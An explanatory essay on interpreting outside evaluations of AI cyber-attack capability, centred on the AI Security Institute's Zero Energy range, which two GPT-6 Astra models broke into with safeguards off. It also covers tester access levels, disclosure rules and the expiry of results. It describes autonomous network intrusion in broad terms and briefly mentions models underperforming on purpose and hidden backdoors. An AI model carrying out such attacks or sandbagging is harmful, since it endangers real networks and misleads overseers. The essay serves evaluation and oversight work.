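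The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts the Zero Energy range with an older one, The Last Ones, which was weakly defended and contained a route that the institute's staff had planted for the attacker to find. Zero Energy has no planted route. The models started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no logins for it. They had to recover the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research systems, with no hints about how to do it.

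| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute refers to "completed" runs because an unrelated fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's. Even 12 successes out of 12 don't rule out occasional failure, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of 12 straight successes. The bigger limit is that all 23 successes were against one network. They are good evidence that the Astra models can reliably beat Zero Energy, but much weaker evidence about how many of 23 different companies they could break into.

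The test is most informative about the models' abilities. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, one way a model can qualify as Critical for cybersecurity is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The institute asked the models for something close to this. Its staff saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done on its earlier ranges. OpenAI had already classed both Astra models as Critical, and Zero Energy gives that judgement some outside support. Switching off the safeguards was right for this purpose, because the threshold concerns what a model can do.

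### What each condition rules out

The institute attached many conditions to the result, each of which rules out a different conclusion. Help Net Security lists most of them.

| Condition of the test | What a reader can't conclude |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | That a customer could do the same with the public product |
| Automatic protection ran, but no person or AI system responded to the attack | That the attack would get past a working security team |
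| Credential Guard, a Windows feature that shields stored login secrets, was off | That the same steps would work where it is on |
| Security updates dated from before September 2026 | That the attacks work on fully updated computers |
| A router error let the models reach internal systems from the start | That they could have got in from outside |
| The goal was one password hash | That they could also find and steal the research, or stay hidden for months |
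| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | That a typical large company would fall in the same way |
| No human attacker worked with the models | How much the models would add to a hacker's own skill |

The router error is the most awkward of these. It let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they skipped the stage of breaking into its outward-facing machines. The institute calls this a position of "assumed compromise". Nobody planted this opening, and Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the institute's own review had missed the error.

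It is unclear how much this weakens the result. The models still had no passwords and had to defeat the internal defences, and real companies misconfigure routers too. The test is best read as describing an attacker who already has a foothold, such as someone who has hidden a small device in the office. The institute plans to test attacks from both outside and inside in the next version.

The phrase "cyber safeguards disabled" doesn't specify whether the models' refusals were removed as well as OpenAI's filters. The difference hardly matters for the Astra models, which succeeded every time, but it matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which refuses most hacking requests even with the filters off. Refusal probably doesn't explain Sol's failures, since it often tried to attack surrounding systems in OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, but a count of refusals would show whether it does.

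The effect of having no defenders is easier to judge because the length of the runs is known. If GPT-6.2 Astra began at six on a Friday evening, its median run would finish on Saturday morning. A company with staff on watch all night would have about 15 hours to notice the attack and stop it. A company whose security staff go home for the weekend is much like Zero Energy in this respect. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, considers such attacks detectable but says this helps only if defenders react in time.

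### A floor for the model

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute wants readers to treat the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about the models, since better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the attack could all improve the results. The institute also ran the tests without internet access, while a real attacker could look things up and download tools.

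The network was also easier to attack than a well-run one because Credential Guard was off, the updates were old, the router was faulty and nobody was watching. The result is therefore a minimum for what these models can do to Zero Energy, but not for what they could do to every company. It may still understate the danger to some companies, because Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

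After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April, the AI Security Institute claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own, once someone had access to the network. It also reported that each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens and that the model was still improving as it approached that limit, which suggests that an attacker with a larger token budget might get further.

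Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* lists what else was missing in April: active defenders, defensive software, and any penalty for setting off alarms. The institute wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it planned ranges with endpoint protection and a live response to attacks. Zero Energy has the endpoint protection but not the live response, so one of the gaps named in April remains.

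### How conditions get lost

The Jakarta Post reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. That was the fastest of its 12 runs, and according to Diario TI it lasted 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long. Which figure is more relevant depends on the adversary. Someone who makes a single attempt should expect something like the median, while someone who runs 12 copies at once might expect one of them to finish in five hours, for a total of about $2,000 at the median price. Running 12 copies at once would also be more likely to set off alarms.

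The cost estimates also depend on the access tested. They use OpenAI's public prices, but the institute tested a version that the public can't buy. A criminal with an ordinary account would face refusals and filters, and a thief with the weights would pay for hardware instead. The $168 figure is a useful measure of how much computing the attack needs, but not of what either attacker would pay.

Mathur's article in the Hindustan Times describes Zero Energy as an attack on a small, weakly defended network, but the institute used that description for the older range. The error makes the result look less impressive than it was. The article does open by distinguishing breaking into a network from starting inside it, so it keeps a condition of the test that many readers would otherwise have missed.

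Conditions can also get lost when one public body uses another's findings. Haigh cited the AI Security Institute's finding that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and reasoned that abilities like Astra's would probably reach open models during 2027. But the institute doesn't claim to know whether open models will match even the jumps that came before Astra, so the forecast goes beyond what the institute measured. Planning for 2027 is still sensible for defenders, because preparing a few months too early does little harm.

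Haigh didn't take the main result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. That second claim draws on what the NCSC knows about how companies protect themselves, and Zero Energy alone could not support it.

### What testers' access lets them claim

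Reports by outside testers are also limited by how much the developer let them see and for how long. Charnock and colleagues separate these limits into access to the model, information about it, and time.

They call access "black-box" if testers can only send prompts and read the results. This can still include helpful-only variants, snapshots from training, the model's written reasoning, and the option to turn filters off. With "grey-box" access, testers can also fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probabilities it gives to possible next words. With "white-box" access, testers can also inspect and alter the model's internal activity and test the filters separately from the model.

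Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. A tester who can only read its replies has to ask the question many times to estimate that rate, but one who can also see the probability the model assigns to each answer has to ask only once.

Testers need information about a model because the same failure can have different causes. If a model doesn't explain a laboratory method, it may not know the method, or the developer may have told it to avoid the subject in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. A tester who can't read the system prompt could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know the method. Other useful information includes what the training data covered, what tools the product has, how the safeguards work, and the results of the developer's own tests.

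Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels. The last column of the table lists the claims that testers could defend at each level.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only variants and filters on or off | System prompt, tools, broad topics in the training data, the safeguards and how well they perform, the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | The model can do the tasks it completed, and the safeguards have the holes that testers found |
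| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tuning, sampling settings, probabilities and the filters' responses | AL1, plus tool configurations and detailed methods from the developer's tests | At least 20 business days | What the model can do after a customer trains it, and how the filters handle attacks aimed at their weak points |
| AL3 | AL2, plus full access to internal activity, custom training methods and the filters themselves | AL2, plus full test reports and transcripts, the make-up of the training data, and rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | The best available case that an ability is absent, and whether the developer's published results hold up |

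Testers need much less access to show that a model can do something than to show that it can't. The institute could establish that Astra beats Zero Energy by giving the model a goal and watching. To claim that Sol can't beat it, testers would at least need to be able to fine-tune Sol, and Taylor and colleagues' investigators made mistakes even with that ability. Under OpenAI's framework, testers who can't overcome a model's deliberate underperformance are to use a cautious upper estimate of what it could do.

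Testers who may fine-tune a model but have only a week with it don't fit any of the levels, so calling their access "AL2" would be misleading. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer need not offer the same depth on all three aspects of access, so a report should state the depth of each one separately. They also warn that one kind of access often can't replace another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves, is very hard to find by prompting, even for someone who has the whole training dataset.

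Preparation helps most with limits on time. According to Diario TI, the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for only four working days, from 10 to 13 November. But it had already built the range. A team that had to design a test from scratch could not have learned nearly as much in that time.

Developers have reasons to resist deeper access. Testers can work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it outputs, a leaked list of weaknesses in the filters would help attackers, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is already within reach, because testers can fine-tune through the developer's servers without holding the weights, and because other industries have long managed auditors with temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. In January 2026 they wrote that no outside evaluators had tried white-box access on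 a closed model. AL3 now looks less hypothetical, since OpenAI's November agreements give the company Goodfire access to the internals of models during training. However, Goodfire is looking for faults in training, not for what a malicious user could get from a model.

### What developers have to disclose

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, a requirement companies could meet in several ways. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to the Code's three standards, with AL1 as best practice, AL2 as the state of the art, and AL3 as more innovative methods. On their reading, the Code calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. They also read it as saying that testers should check the safeguards under adversarial pressure and receive the system prompt, training data, test sets and earlier results where relevant.

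The Code asks developers to give outsiders who monitor a model after release the version with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues argue that the same should apply before release because the security risks are similar. This inference is reasonable, but a company that wanted to offer less access could dispute it.

Practice has fallen short of the Code even on length of access, the easiest part to measure. In their survey of published reports, Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a quarter of the Code's 20 days. They found no company that had given more than 20. OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. That helps, but METR can't tell from a yes or no whether both sets of tests had the same blind spot. Access for testing safeguards has been better. OpenAI and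 Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their filters, along with documents on known weaknesses. The survey used only public information, so companies may have given more access than it found.

All these rules concern what testers receive, so a developer could follow them and still publish only one line about the result. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers what developers publish. Charnock and colleagues think its template lets developers describe their tests more fully without revealing dangerous details. Developers can't always publish everything, because a complete transcript may name a pathogen or expose a weakness in the safeguards.

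At a minimum, readers need to know the version tested, the safeguards in force, the elicitation methods and the baseline. The accounts of Zero Energy cover the first three fairly well. The version tested was a pre-release one and could differ slightly from the model that OpenAI launched in mid-November. The baseline is weaker because the institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Diario TI, citing another summary, reports that the NCSC's reviewers had found no complete route to the goal. This suggests that the task was hard for people too, but the reviewers studied the design, which is much less work than spending days attacking it.

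### When a conclusion expires

OpenAI's 2025 framework can require a new assessment when the company adds significant features, offers fine-tuning, or publishes the weights. A chatbot that was safe when it could only write text may not be safe once it can run programs and send emails. OpenAI expects to update its models too often to repeat every long study, so it plans to rely on tests it can run frequently, with occasional deeper ones to check that the frequent tests still work.

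Each of these triggers is the developer's own decision, but a result can also go out of date while the developer does nothing. Someone may write better scaffolding that gets GPT-5.6 Sol through Zero Energy, and the finding that it fails would no longer hold. The finding that the Astra models succeeded will remain true of the versions tested, but it will gradually become less relevant to real networks as companies install newer security updates.

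The institute had expected no public model to complete the Zero Energy range in 2026, according to Diario TI, but both Astra models now complete it every time. Later models can't score higher, so the range can show further progress only through shorter times and lower costs, as it did between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. To find out what the next model can do that these can't, the institute will need a harder range, and this one took five months to build.

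The conclusions readers draw for themselves also become outdated. Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The Frontier Model Forum suggests expiry dates for test results. If reports had them too, a reader who found a report two years later would know to look for a newer one.

### An example scope statement

A scope statement is a short paragraph beside the main result that gives the test conditions and the limits of the conclusion, so that anyone who quotes the result can quote them too. This example is for an invented test of an invented model.

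> Testers assessed the 4 May 2027 version of Heron 2 before its release, with the developer's filters off and its refusal training in place. The model declined 3 of 120 tasks. Twelve professional security testers had 20 working days, web access and their usual tools, but could not train the model. They took a median of 9 hours to gain control of a copy of a hospital network that nobody was defending, compared with 31 hours for 12 similar testers using the best open-weight model available on 1 May 2027. These results support a conclusion about skilled users who get past the filters, but not about what ordinary customers can get from the model, whether a security team would notice an attack, or what someone could do after training the model further. The result expires on 1 November 2027, or sooner if the developer updates the model, offers fine-tuning, publishes the weights or adds a major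 feature.
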